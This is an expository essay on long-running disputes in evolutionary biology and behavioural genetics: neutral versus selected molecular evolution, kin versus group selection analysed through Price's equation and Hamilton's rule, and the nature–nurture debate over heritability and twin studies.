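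Galtier wonders why this argument has aroused strong feelings for fifty years, although the early stages of most advances are soon forgotten. Scarce data made extreme positions easy to hold. People who study vertebrates, which have relatively small populations, see more drift than people who study fruit flies or microbes. He also suspects a difference of temperament. Biologists who came to DNA through a love of animals and plants want to study adaptation, and a theory of changes that do nothing seems pointless to them. Those who find genomes interesting in themselves think that claiming selection without first ruling out drift is close to malpractice. Galtier admits he sides with the second group.

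### Useful mutations that do not last

In *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution*, Song and colleagues (2025) challenged the theory with data from deep mutational scans, in which researchers make thousands of versions of a gene, each with a small change, and measure how well the cells carrying them grow. The scans were done in yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*, and the main set covered 21 genes. On the order of 1 percent of the mutations that changed an amino acid were beneficial.

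That would be a very large concession to selectionism, though it sounds like a small one. By a standard approximation, a new mutation with a small advantage *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of reaching fixation. If *s* is 0.001, that is 1 in 500. In a population of ten million, the effective size that Song and colleagues used for yeast, a neutral mutation's chance is tens of thousands of times lower. Beneficial mutations would then account for nearly all substitutions even if they made up only 1 percent of new mutations. One of the paper's referees put their share of substitutions at about 99 percent.

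Taken at face value, the scans imply that amino-acid changes should accumulate more than 10,000 times as fast as synonymous ones. Comparisons between species show that they almost always accumulate more slowly. Chen and Zhang (2020) had already pointed this out in *Antagonistic pleiotropy conceals molecular adaptations in changing environments*, when they contrasted laboratory evolution with genome comparisons.

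Both papers attribute the contradiction to changing environments. A mutation that helps yeast in one medium often harms it in another, an effect called antagonistic pleiotropy. If the environment changes before the mutation has spread to the whole population, or reached fixation, selection starts to act against it and it usually disappears. The population is always adapting, but few of its adaptations last, and most of the changes that do reach fixation are neutral. Useful mutations have time to reach fixation if conditions change very slowly, but hardly begin to spread if conditions change very fast.

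To test this, Song and colleagues let yeast evolve for about 800 generations in ten changing environments and compared it with yeast kept in constant ones. Each changing environment consisted of ten media and had 12 replicate populations. A smaller share of the substitutions were beneficial in the changing environments, as the model predicts. The difference was statistically significant in only five of the ten individual comparisons, but it was clear when they combined all ten.

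In the published referees' reports, one referee objected that the scans left out essential genes, in which many mutations kill the cell, and so might exaggerate the share of mutations that are beneficial. Song and colleagues replied that fewer than a fifth of the genes in either organism are essential, so including them would lower the predicted rate of amino-acid change by less than a fifth. The same referee worried that many of the benefits were barely above the limit of detection. In response, Song and colleagues applied stricter statistical cutoffs and also made a calculation that assumed a tenth as many beneficial mutations as the scans had shown. The predicted rate of amino-acid change was still well above the synonymous rate.

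Other objections are harder to answer with the same data. A few genes may not represent a genome, and nobody knows how common beneficial mutations are outside the laboratory. The yeast experiment tested the changing-environment model, not the neutral theory, as Song and colleagues agreed when the referee pressed them. They had also suggested that the model might matter even more for multicellular organisms than for single-celled ones. Olivier Tenaillon, a referee, thought the opposite was equally possible, because a long-lived animal experiences many environments in its lifetime and a mutation's effect is averaged over all of them.

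Two referees who had asked for substantial changes were satisfied with the revision. A commentary in the same journal, *Deep mutational scans clarify the record of evolution* (2025), presents the work as reconciling the laboratory results with the long-term record. Song and colleagues leave open how much a population suffers when many of its common mutations suddenly become harmful.

One referee complained that the manuscript treated the neutral theory as a bit of a straw man, and Song and colleagues toned down their claim to have shaken its foundations. They still question the theory's general validity in the revised version, which is fair as far as the supply of mutations goes. Kimura held that beneficial mutations are rare, but they are more common in these scans than his theory allows. He also held that most substitutions are neutral, and under the new model they largely are, so selectionists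 and neutralists could both cite the paper in support of their views.

### Knowledge gained and lost

Relative frequency disputes may seldom establish the frequency, but Karen Kovaka argued in 2021 that they are worth having because biologists learn from them under what conditions each process operates. To show that sympatric speciation is common, its supporters had to find out what it requires, and their opponents had to find out what prevents it. The neutralist–selectionist dispute fits her argument well. Nobody can say what share of all substitutions is adaptive, but geneticists know that the power of drift depends on population size, and they may now be learning what difference a changing environment makes.

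Kovaka and Novick add that gaining this knowledge can mean losing other knowledge. They distinguish the claim that a cause can produce an effect from the claim that it did so in a particular case. Suppose that two species really did arise through geographic separation, and that biologists say so because the best models rule out anything else. Then somebody discovers that speciation without a barrier is possible under the same conditions. The old explanation is still true, but biologists lack adequate grounds for it until new evidence excludes the alternative. They understand speciation better but can explain fewer cases of it, and if knowledge is true belief with adequate grounds, they have lost some of their knowledge of how particular species arose.

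A reviewer of Kovaka and Novick's paper objected that the old explanation never had adequate grounds and only seemed to, because biologists had neglected a serious alternative. Kovaka and Novick reply that scientists can only apply the standards of evidence available at the time. If grounds were adequate only when no later discovery could undermine them, scientists could never tell whether their grounds were adequate. This reply is convincing when good models had excluded the alternative or nobody had thought of it, but less so when biologists had simply stopped looking. They accept that some deliberate search for alternatives is necessary.

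Human DNA contains long stretches that are unusually rich in the letters G and C. In 1986 two researchers proposed that these were an adaptation to warm blood, since mammals and birds seemed to have them and fish and amphibians did not. Selection looked even more likely when later data showed that G and C variants were more common within mammal species than A and T variants. The main cause turned out to be GC-biased gene conversion, a quirk of recombination. An individual that inherits a G or C version from one parent and an A or T version from the other passes on the G or C version slightly more than half the time, whether or not that version helps the organism.

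Galtier calls this discovery perhaps one of the greatest successes of the dispute, since it came from the failure of both sides' explanations. But biased gene conversion leaves traces that resemble those of selection, so geneticists who see such traces now have to rule it out before they can attribute them to selection.

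## Showing that two theories describe the same change: kin selection and group selection

Evolutionary biologists have long disputed how animals evolved to help each other at their own expense. One side credits kin selection, which favors helping relatives because they tend to carry the same genes. The other credits group selection, in which groups with many helpers do better than groups with few. In 1975 the British biologist William Hamilton showed that both approaches can give the same figure for the same evolutionary change. Many biologists concluded that the two sides had nothing to disagree about, unlike the neutralists and selectionists, who argued about two processes, drift and selection, that everyone agreed were different. But the dispute over kin and group selection has continued for another half century.

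Biologists call a behavior altruistic if it lowers the actor's fitness, roughly the number of offspring it leaves, and raises the fitness of another individual. Motives don't matter, so a bacterium can be an altruist. The most extreme altruists are the workers in ant and termite colonies, which give up reproduction to help others reproduce. Liao, Rong and Queller recount in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* that these workers troubled Darwin, who thought some kind of selection on families or groups must have produced them.

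### The good of the group

Until the 1960s, biologists often explained social behavior by its benefit to the group or the species, without asking how natural selection would produce it. In 1962 the British zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards turned this idea into an explicit theory. He held that animals limit their own breeding so that the population does not exhaust its food, and that the group's interest prevails when it conflicts with the individual's. But an animal that ignores the limit leaves more offspring than its neighbors do, so its descendants should take over.

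Hamilton offered a different explanation of altruism in 1964. A gene that makes its carrier help a relative can spread because the relative may well carry the same gene. Hamilton's rule states that selection favors the behavior if

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the actor, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness is one half for full siblings, one quarter for half-siblings and one eighth for cousins. If helping costs an animal one offspring, helping a full sibling pays when the sibling gains more than two.

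John Maynard Smith named this process kin selection in the same year and built a model of group selection for comparison. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) describes how his analysis convinced many biologists that group selection needs special conditions, such as small groups that exchange few migrants. In 1966 George Williams argued against explaining a trait by selection between groups if selection between individuals could explain it more simply. Most biologists came to regard group selection as weak or unnecessary.

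Group selection returned in the 1970s in a more modest form. Its new supporters accepted that selfish individuals usually do better than altruists within a group, and asked when differences between groups could outweigh this. In some of their models, individuals interact in temporary groups and then mix before forming new ones. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (Kramer and Meunier, 2016) explains that without this mixing, selfish individuals seem bound to take over every group eventually. Many biologists now call the theory multilevel selection.

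### Price's equation

The two theories can be compared using an equation based on covariance, a statistical measure. It came from George Price, a chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and as a science journalist before taking up evolutionary theory in London. He published the equation in 1970 and a more general version in 1972.

The covariance of two quantities measures how much they rise and fall together. For height and number of offspring, it is the average across individuals of each one's difference from the average height multiplied by its difference from the average number of offspring. The covariance is positive if taller individuals tend to have more offspring and negative if they tend to have fewer. The average of height times number of offspring, minus the product of the two averages, gives the same answer. Variance is the covariance of a quantity with itself and measures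 how much the quantity varies.

Let *p* be 1 for an altruist and 0 for anyone else, and let *w* be an individual's number of offspring. The average of *p*, written *p̄*, is then the share of altruists in the population. If all offspring take after their parent, the share of altruists among them is the average of *wp* divided by the average fitness *w̄*, because *wp* counts only the offspring of altruists. Subtracting the old share and multiplying by *w̄* gives

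*w̄* × (change in *p̄*) = (average of *wp*) − *w̄p̄* = Cov(*w*, *p*).

The altruists' share therefore rises if altruists have more offspring than average. The full equation has a second term for systematic differences between parents and offspring. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation follows from definitions alone. It does not predict which individuals will have more offspring, and no observation could contradict it. It is useful because the covariance can be split into parts in more than one way.

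### One population counted twice

Suppose a population consists of two groups of ten. Group A has eight altruists and group B has two. Everyone starts with a fitness of 1, each altruist loses 0.1, and everyone gains 0.5 times the share of altruists in their group. Fitness here is the average number of offspring, so it can be a fraction.

| | Individuals | Offspring each | Offspring in total |
|---|---|---|---|
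| Altruists in group A | 8 | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| Others in group A | 2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Altruists in group B | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Others in group B | 8 | 1.1 | 8.8 |

Altruists have fewer offspring than non-altruists in both groups. Their share falls from 80 to 78.8 percent in group A and from 20 to 18.5 percent in group B. But group A produces more offspring than group B, so the altruists' share of the whole population rises from 50 to 51.67 percent, or 12.4 of the 24 offspring.

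A group selectionist divides the covariance into a part between groups and a part within them. Average fitness is 1.32 in group A and 1.08 in group B, so A is 0.12 above the overall average of 1.2 and B is 0.12 below it. The share of altruists is 0.3 above the average of 0.5 in A and 0.3 below it in B. The covariance between groups is therefore 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.036. Within each group, altruists are 0.1 less fit than the others and the variance of *p* is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the covariance is −0.1 × 0.16 = −0.016. The two parts add up to 0.020.

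A kin selectionist compares what an altruist gives up with what it gains from living among other altruists. *The causal meaning of Hamilton’s rule* gives the standard method, from the biologist David Queller, which treats fitness as the sum of an effect of the individual's own genes and an effect of its partners' genes. Here the effects are −0.1 and 0.5. The average altruist lives in a group that is 68 percent altruists, and the average non-altruist in one that is 32 percent altruists. The difference, 0.36, is the relatedness *r*. It also equals the variance between groups, 0.09, divided by the total variance, 0.25. Altruists therefore gain 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18 more than others from their groups and lose 0.1, so they end up 0.08 ahead. Multiplying by the total variance gives 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.020, as before.

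| | Increase | Decrease | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between groups and within groups | 0.036 | −0.016 | 0.020 |
| Benefit from partners and cost to self | 0.045 | −0.025 | 0.020 |

Dividing 0.020 by the average fitness of 1.2 gives 0.0167, the rise already found by counting offspring. The entries in the two rows differ by 0.009 because group A, with more altruists, bears more of the total cost. The group selectionist subtracts that extra cost from group A's advantage, while the kin selectionist lists it with the other costs. Other numbers would give different entries, but the sums would still match.

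Relatedness in this calculation measures how much more likely altruists are than non-altruists to encounter an altruist. Common ancestry is the usual cause, but Hamilton soon realized that it is not the only one. Relatedness can also be negative, when individuals are less likely than others to encounter their own type. Natural selection can then favor harming such partners even if doing so somewhat reduces an individual's own reproduction. This insight led to a theory of how spite evolves.

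### What the result settled

Gardner concludes that kin selection and group selection were never competing hypotheses and that the long debate was "largely over nothing". The two calculations give the same total change, so no experiment that counts offspring could show which is correct.

The comparison also showed that both theories require altruists to cluster. In the example, altruism spreads only if *r* exceeds 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If a large population formed groups of ten at random, *r* would average only 0.1, because each altruist makes up a tenth of its own group. The kin calculation would then give (0.1 × 0.5 − 0.1) × 0.25 = −0.0125. The group calculation would give the same total, because the part between groups would shrink to 0.010 and the part within them would grow to −0.0225. A group selectionist would attribute the decline to the groups being too similar, and a kin selectionist would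 attribute it to altruists helping too many non-altruists.

Price's equation also does not imply that selection between groups is always stronger or always weaker than selection within them. Wynne-Edwards was wrong to assume that the group's interest must prevail, but people who dismissed group selection as weak in principle also needed evidence for their view.

Gardner's phrase suits the later dispute better than the earlier one. Rearranging an equation cannot show whether any animal really breeds less for the sake of its group. Williams and Maynard Smith objected to Wynne-Edwards on substantive grounds, mainly that selfish individuals would undermine the process he described. The result applies much better to people who agreed on who helped whom and how many offspring each had, but disagreed about which theory explained it.

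Some critics think the result is not very informative. In 2012 the economist Matthijs van Veelen and three colleagues compared Price's equation to an old footballers' joke, in which a reporter asks a player how his team will win the next game and he answers that it will score more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that this answer is useless to the reporter but essential for a child who does not yet know the aim of the game. He thinks the equation defines selection in the same way. That is a good defense of the equation, though a definition of selection does not explain why selection favors a particular trait.

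### Equal totals and different causes

The parts of a sum need not correspond to separate causes. Suppose that running fast gives a gazelle 0.1 more offspring without affecting any other gazelle. One herd has eight fast gazelles out of ten and another has two. The average fitness of the herds is 1.08 and 1.02, and the usual calculation gives a change of 0.009 from selection between herds and 0.016 from selection within them. More than a third of the change appears as selection between groups, although only because one herd contains more fast gazelles. The kin calculation gives a better account of the causes here, because it attributes all of the change to the effect of a gazelle's speed on its own fitness.

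A method called contextual analysis avoids this mistake by estimating how an individual's fitness depends on its own trait and, separately, on its group's average. For the gazelles, the group's effect is zero. For the altruists, the effect of the individual's own trait is −0.1 and the group's effect is 0.5, the same numbers as in the kin calculation. A contextual analyst regards the 0.5 as an effect of the group, whereas a kin selectionist regards it as a benefit from partners.

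Contextual analysis has trouble with other cases. Suppose each herd's pasture supports exactly ten young, and fast gazelles take more than their share of these places. Every herd then produces ten offspring, so there is no selection between herds in the ordinary sense. But a gazelle with fast companions leaves fewer offspring than an equally fast one with slow companions, and this counts as a group effect in contextual analysis. Gardner rejects the method as a theory of group selection because it still measures the fitness of individuals rather than of groups.

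Martins and Nomura, who draw on philosophers including Samir Okasha, conclude that no method of dividing up the total can identify the causes by itself. A biologist has to know how the differences in fitness arose before choosing a method. This is the main gap in the argument that the dispute was "largely over nothing" because the totals are equal. Two people who agree that altruists will rise to 51.67 percent may still disagree about what would happen if somebody moved an altruist from group A to group B.

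The equivalence also has limits that its supporters acknowledge. Kramer and Meunier point out that the group calculation works only if individuals belong to groups that do not overlap. In a population where every animal interacts with its own neighbors, who have other neighbors in turn, kin selectionists can still calculate *r*, but group selectionists have no groups to compare. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has therefore proposed using "kin selection" for populations where relatives interact a great deal and "group selection" for those where groups have clear and lasting boundaries. Many populations have both features, so the difference is one of degree.

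Group fitness can also mean two things. In the example, it was the average number of offspring that a group's members leave. But some groups reproduce as wholes, for instance by splitting, and their fitness can mean the number of new groups they produce. A group whose members have many offspring need not split more often. Hamilton showed the equivalence for the first meaning, so it does not automatically cover selection among groups that produce other groups.

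Part of the dispute was merely verbal. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (Smith 2020) shows that the two camps define altruism differently. In the example, each altruist receives a tenth of the benefit it creates, or 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 it loses by helping. In groups of four, it would receive a quarter, or 0.125, and gain overall. It would still have fewer offspring than the selfish members of its own group, who receive the same benefit and lose nothing. Group selectionists therefore call its behavior weakly altruistic, while kin selectionists do not call it altruistic at all, because the helper gains. If the two camps applied Chalmers's test and stopped using the word "altruism", they would have nothing left to disagree about in this case.

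### The exchange in *Nature*

The dispute became more heated than ever in 2010, thirty-five years after Hamilton showed the equivalence, when *Nature* published an article by the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita and the entomologist Edward O. Wilson. They questioned the value of Hamilton's theory of inclusive fitness, the basis of decades of research on social behavior (Woodford 2019, *Evaluating inclusive fitness*). An individual's inclusive fitness counts the effects of its behavior on its own offspring and on those of others, weighted by relatedness. The article was especially provocative because Wilson had once been a leading supporter of Hamilton's explanation of sterile workers.

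According to *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk*, the article argued that inclusive fitness was neither useful nor necessary for explaining eusociality, the way of life of species with sterile workers. Critics answered that the theory had inspired forty years of successful field research, and 137 biologists signed one of the replies. The number of signatures shows what the profession thought and how much it cared, but not whether the mathematics was right.

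The two sides made seemingly contradictory claims that can both be defended, because they rely on different definitions of cost and benefit. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) quotes the 2010 article as stating that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds", and the 137 as stating that inclusive fitness is as general as the genetic theory of natural selection itself. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (van Veelen, 2018) distinguishes the two definitions. On the counterfactual definition, the cost is what an individual would lose by helping instead of not helping, and Hamilton's rule can fail. On the regression definition, the cost and benefit are whatever numbers make a simple additive formula fit the observed fitnesses most closely, and the rule always gives the right direction of change.

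Later exchanges were narrower but no friendlier. In *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality*, Nowak and Allen (2015) accused their opponents of dubious mathematics and of misrepresenting the 2010 article. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) replied in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* that theorists would go on debating exact equivalence, but "the rest of us want to know whether it matters for biology". They thought exact equivalence did not matter for eusociality. They understood Nowak and Allen to say that relatedness matters, but that other factors decide which species become eusocial if relatedness is equally high in all of them. Queller and colleagues found this completely obvious from Hamilton's rule. If both sides accepted that much, the remaining dispute was mostly about who had said it first and how much credit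 the theory deserved.

### When one act of help depends on another

In the two groups of ten, each altruist adds the same benefit whatever the others do, but in real cooperation the benefit often depends on how others act. One wolf may be unable to bring down a moose that two can kill. Suppose that individuals in a large population form pairs at random. Each cooperator loses 0.1, and each partner gains 0.4 if both cooperate. The net effect of helping on a cooperator therefore depends on its partner, with a loss of 0.1 if the partner is selfish and a gain of 0.3 if the partner cooperates.

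The regression method calculates the cost and benefit that best fit the actual fitnesses, and these values depend on how common cooperators already are.

| Share of cooperators | Cost | Benefit | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.06 | 0.04 | Cooperators decrease |
| 25 percent | 0 | 0.10 | No change |
| 50 percent | −0.10 | 0.20 | Cooperators increase |

Relatedness is zero because the pairs form at random, so Hamilton's rule predicts that cooperation will increase only when its cost is negative. This prediction is correct in every row. But the supposed cost of cooperating shrinks and then becomes a gain, even though the rules of the interaction stay the same. A biologist who measured a cost of 0.06 in one population would be badly misled if they applied that figure to the next.

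van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, therefore rejected the equivalence outright. He noted that advocates of group selection had largely accepted it, which left him disagreeing with both sides. Statisticians, he complained, try hard to avoid fitting straight lines to curved relationships, whereas users of Price's equation do it on purpose. He also distinguished kin selection, a process involving relatives, from Hamilton's rule, a formula. Individuals may cluster for reasons other than descent, and he does not regard selection among them as kin selection. His opponents mean something broader by "kin", so this part of the objection again concerns a word. The complaint about straight lines does not.

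Defenders of inclusive fitness accept some of the criticism. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* concedes that inclusive fitness is undefined to the extent that effects do not add up, although the regression form of Hamilton's rule still gives the direction of change. It defends inclusive fitness as a worthwhile approximation. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that the regression form covers every case of natural selection, even those where *r* is zero, and that it is reasonable to ask what such an abstract rule explains.

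In 2025 van Veelen proposed a way to resolve the dispute. The altruists in the earlier example had 0.08 more offspring on average than the others, so an even simpler rule would be that a trait spreads if its carriers have more offspring. This rule is always correct, as Hamilton's is, but biologists prefer Hamilton's because it shows that altruists lose offspring through their own behavior and gain them through their partners'. He argues that a rule can therefore be general and correct without being the best one. For the same reason, when effects depend on each other, biologists should choose a rule that shows the dependence.

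For pairs, such a rule is

*rb* + *r*\**b*\* > *c*,

where *b*\* is the extra benefit when both cooperate and *r*\* = (1 − *r*)*p̄* + *r*. Queller had suggested an equivalent rule in 1985. In the random pairs, *r* is zero, so *r*\* equals the share of cooperators. The condition becomes 0.4*p̄* > 0.1, and cooperators increase once they make up more than a quarter of the population. The costs and benefits now stay constant, and only the share changes. Van Veelen's general version adds further terms of this kind for more complicated interactions. If *b*\* is zero, Hamilton's original rule comes back.

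He writes that whether Hamilton's rule holds is an "ill-posed" question that biologists can stop trying to answer, which closely matches the idea of reframing. He says they should instead find out how fitness depends on behavior in each species and then use the rule that fits. The press office of his university, the University of Amsterdam, went further in *The science of sacrifice* (2025), announcing that the work resolved one of the biggest theoretical disputes in evolutionary biology.

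The journal's editors called van Veelen's paper valuable and convincing but "not entirely new". In the published reviews of *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, one referee pointed out that the regression form was already general in the range of cases it covers. Van Veelen had widened the choice of formulas to fit. Allen (2025), a critic of the older method, welcomed the greater realism in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*. But he added that the new rules can only describe the outcome of selection better than the old one, not predict it, because whoever applies them must already know the outcome. Van Veelen's constant costs and benefits would help predict later generations if the fitted formula captured the interaction and researchers also knew how individuals find partners.

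### Whether biologists stopped arguing

Martins and Nomura looked for an answer in the literature. They found 94 studies of models of group or multilevel selection, of which 68 discussed the equivalence. The positions were as follows:

| Position | Studies |
|---|---|
| It depends on the case or the assumptions | 39 |
| Mathematically equivalent, but different as explanations | 14 |
| Equivalent, with no such reservation | 12 |
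| Not equivalent | 3 |

The last row gives Gardner's side some support, since hardly anyone denies the equivalence altogether. But only 12 of the 68 studies accept it without reservation. One person classified all the studies, which came from a July 2025 search for papers with terms such as "group selection" and "model" in their titles or keywords. The search would have missed biologists who decided long ago that the matter was closed and returned to other research. The figures therefore describe the people still taking part in the discussion, and probably make the field look more divided than it is.

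Much of the remaining disagreement is about adaptation. Selection between groups may increase a trait without making the group a well-designed whole like an organism. Kin selectionists mostly want to explain apparent design, and they like inclusive fitness because individuals often behave as though trying to maximize it. People who use the group approach more often study how a population changes during selection. Kramer and Meunier think the approaches complement each other for this reason. Smith makes a similar case for human culture, where researchers often model whole groups competing through their customs and a calculation based on relatives can be awkward.

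Some of the old questions are still open in nearly their original form. In *Response to Reviewers of Williams' Rule* (2024), David Sloan Wilson, a longtime advocate of group selection, still challenges Williams's claim that selection at higher levels is invariably weak. Price's equation specifies what to measure, but biologists still have to measure the strength of selection between groups species by species, as with the frequencies they argued over in the neutralist dispute.

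Inclusive fitness has also drawn a new criticism from Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions, who argue that it leaves out too much of the help an individual receives. They want biologists to replace it with "folk inclusive fitness", which adds this help back in. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that the critics have misread Hamilton. They argue that he told biologists to leave out only the help peculiar to an individual's surroundings and to keep the average help that everyone receives. Adding all the help back, they say, would count some offspring twice, once for the parent and once for the helper, and the new measure gives correct predictions only when two errors happen to cancel. Both measures assign fitness to individuals, so biologists could settle this argument without deciding anything about group selection.

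## Breaking up a badly posed question: nature versus nurture

The dispute over nature and nurture is about how much people are shaped by their genes and how much by their upbringing and surroundings. Like the supporters of kin and group selection, researchers partition one measured quantity, here the variance of a trait. But this answers a narrower question than most people had in mind. Scientists have gradually replaced the old question with several more precise ones, at least one of which has led to a new dispute.

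### Galton and Jensen

The opposition between nature and nurture comes from Francis Galton, a cousin of Darwin's who wrote about heredity in the second half of the nineteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, he contrasted nature, the inherited biological material behind some traits, with nurture. He was also the first to propose studying twins to find out what nature contributes.

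The fight became fiercest after the American educational psychologist Arthur Jensen published *How Much Can We Boost IQ and Scholastic Achievement?* (1969). Jensen argued that programs of extra schooling for disadvantaged children had produced no lasting gains, and that educators should therefore reconsider their belief that differences in IQ are almost entirely environmental. He put the heritability of IQ, roughly the share of the variation among people that comes from genetic differences, at about 80 percent. In a later summary in Citation Classics (1978), he added that genes might well be strongly implicated in the average difference of about 15 IQ points between black and white Americans.

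Some protesters demanded that his university dismiss him, and others threatened him. In *Has Compensatory Education Failed?* (1969), a scholarly reply in the same journal, the psychologist J. McVicker Hunt found the claim of high heritability unsubstantiated and the conclusion about racial groups even less well supported.

The calculation behind that conclusion can look convincing. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so their variance is 15², or 225. If 80 percent of this is genetic, the environmental variance is 45, which gives an environmental standard deviation of about 6.7 points. For environment alone to explain a 15-point gap between two groups, one group's average environment would have to be more than two of these standard deviations worse than the other's. Jensen's supporters found so large a difference implausible.

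In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin showed what is wrong with such reasoning. Suppose a gardener takes two handfuls of seed from the same mixed bag and plants one in uniformly good soil and the other in uniformly poor soil. Within each plot, all the differences in height are genetic, so heritability is 100 percent, yet the difference in average height between the plots is entirely due to the soil. Applied to these plots, the calculation about IQ would wrongly seem to rule out any environmental explanation of the gap, because the environmental variance within each plot is zero.

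The seed example shows that heritability within groups cannot establish that the gap in IQ is genetic, but it does not prove that the gap is environmental. Many philosophers have repeated the point, and *How heritability misleads about race* (Block, 1995) used it against *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that had revived Jensen's argument. Jensen's defenders reply that a cause acting on everyone in one group and nobody in the other, like the poor soil, is hard to find among people. Heritability estimates do not help to decide whether such causes exist.

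### Why the question has no answer for one person

Nobody can work out how many centimeters of a person's height come from genes and how many from food and health, although Galton's opposition of nature and nurture suggests that this is possible. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, explained why by comparing two ways of building a wall. If two men each lay bricks, counting each man's bricks is a fair way to divide the credit. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks would be absurd, because neither man could have built any of the wall alone. Genes and environment likewise produce a person's height together, and neither could produce any of it alone.

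A difference in height between two people can have a definite cause, even though neither person's height can be divided into shares due to genes and environment. If one identical twin went hungry as a child and grew up 5 centimeters shorter than the other, the hunger may explain all 5 centimeters, but it does not follow that food supplied a particular share of either twin's height.

Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, describes it as widely accepted that it makes no sense to credit one factor in a single case, but adds that one factor may well be responsible for more of the variation in a population. Scientists who wanted to quantify the influence of nature and nurture therefore studied variation in populations.

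### What heritability measures

In the simplest case, the variance of a trait in a population is the sum of the variance due to genetic differences and the variance due to environmental ones. Heritability is the genetic part divided by the total:

heritability = *V*<sub>G</sub> / (*V*<sub>G</sub> + *V*<sub>E</sub>).

Suppose the genetic variance of a test score is 30 and the environmental variance is 70. Heritability is then 30/100, or 0.30. If a government gives all children much the same food and schooling, and the environmental variance falls to 10, heritability rises to 30/40, or 0.75, although no gene has changed. A policy that succeeds in making children's opportunities more equal should therefore raise heritability.

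Heritability is therefore a fact about a population at a particular time. It is also a poor guide to whether genes are needed for a trait. Genes direct the growth of human hands, but most variation in the number of fingers adults have probably comes from accidents, so the heritability of finger number would be low. And a highly heritable trait may be easy to change. Lewontin pointed out that if heritable traits couldn't be changed, nobody could treat inborn errors of metabolism. Children with one of these, phenylketonuria, can avoid most of the harm by keeping to a special diet.

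Animal breeders use heritability for a more limited purpose, and it works well for them. They need "narrow" heritability, which counts only genetic effects that add up, because parents pass these on reliably. If a breeder selects parents that average 10 units above the herd and their offspring average 3 units above it, the narrow heritability is 3/10, or 0.3. The breeder can use this figure to predict the next generation if conditions stay much the same.

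### Crossing responses

The simple sum leaves out gene–environment interaction, which occurs when the effect of an environment depends on a person's genes. The extreme case is one in which each genotype does best where the other does worst. Lewontin drew this as a pair of crossing lines, and it is easy to put into numbers:

| | First environment | Second environment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype A | 10 | 20 | 15 |
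| Genotype B | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Average | 15 | 15 | 15 |

If each combination is equally common, every individual is 5 units from the average of 15, so the variance is 25. Both genotypes average 15, and so do both environments, so neither genotype nor environment explains any of the variance on its own. The interaction accounts for all of it. Yet genes and environment matter a great deal to everybody, because anyone who moved to the other environment would gain or lose 10 units.

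The result also depends on where individuals live. Suppose that 90 percent of each genotype live in the first environment. Genotype A then averages 11 and genotype B averages 19, so each is 4 away from the overall average and the genetic variance is 16. Heritability rises from 0 to 16/25, or 0.64. If everybody lived in the first environment, it would be 1, and a researcher would find no sign of interaction.

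Lewontin also concluded that removing one source of variation can increase the total variance, whereas Jensen had described each part of the variance as what would remain if the other source were removed. Suppose one genotype scores 10 everywhere, while another scores 10 in poor surroundings and 20 in rich ones. If people are spread evenly across both genotypes and both surroundings, the variance is 18.75. If everyone moves to rich surroundings, half score 10 and half score 20, and the variance rises to 25.

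Jensen's article had included a graph of how IQ might respond to better environments. The lines for different genotypes never crossed and moved further apart as the environment improved. If this were right, spending money on schools for everyone would raise scores but widen the gaps. Lewontin wrote that there was "not a scintilla of evidence" for the picture. He wanted geneticists to study such lines, which they call norms of reaction, and to "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities".

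One objection to Lewontin's argument is that crossings may be rare in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many evolutionary biologists assume that interactions generally contribute little to the variance. The philosopher Neven Sesardic has attacked his colleagues for accepting the argument too readily. Lewontin had some evidence from the 1940s, when Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky raised fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes at three temperatures and many of the survival curves crossed. But he admitted that nobody can draw such curves for complex human traits, because researchers cannot raise the same person several times.

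He also warned against concluding that interactions are unimportant because a study finds little interaction. As in the example where everyone lives in the first environment, lines may cross just outside the range that the population experiences. This is a good reason not to use heritability to predict the effects of a new kind of school. It is a weaker objection to using heritability to describe the present population, which is all that some researchers want. *Diversity and its causes* raises a difficulty for those who want more. To calculate one heritability for all conditions, they would have to decide how common each genotype and environment should be, and nothing in biology settles this.

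### What twins can show

Since researchers cannot breed people or assign them to homes, they have mostly estimated human heritability by comparing identical and fraternal twins. Identical twins share practically all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home, so if identical twins are more alike in a trait than fraternal twins, their greater genetic similarity may be the reason.

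Let *A* be the share of the variance due to additive genetic differences and *C* the share due to the environment that twins have in common. The correlation between identical twins, *r*<sub>MZ</sub>, is then *A* + *C*, and the correlation between fraternal twins, *r*<sub>DZ</sub>, is ½*A* + *C*. Subtracting the second from the first leaves ½*A*, so

*h*² = *A* = 2(*r*<sub>MZ</sub> − *r*<sub>DZ</sub>).

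In one textbook-style example, the correlation for height is 0.95 in identical twins and 0.55 in fraternal twins. Heritability is twice the difference, or 0.80. The shared environment accounts for another 0.15 of the total variance, and unshared experiences and measurement error account for the remaining 0.05.

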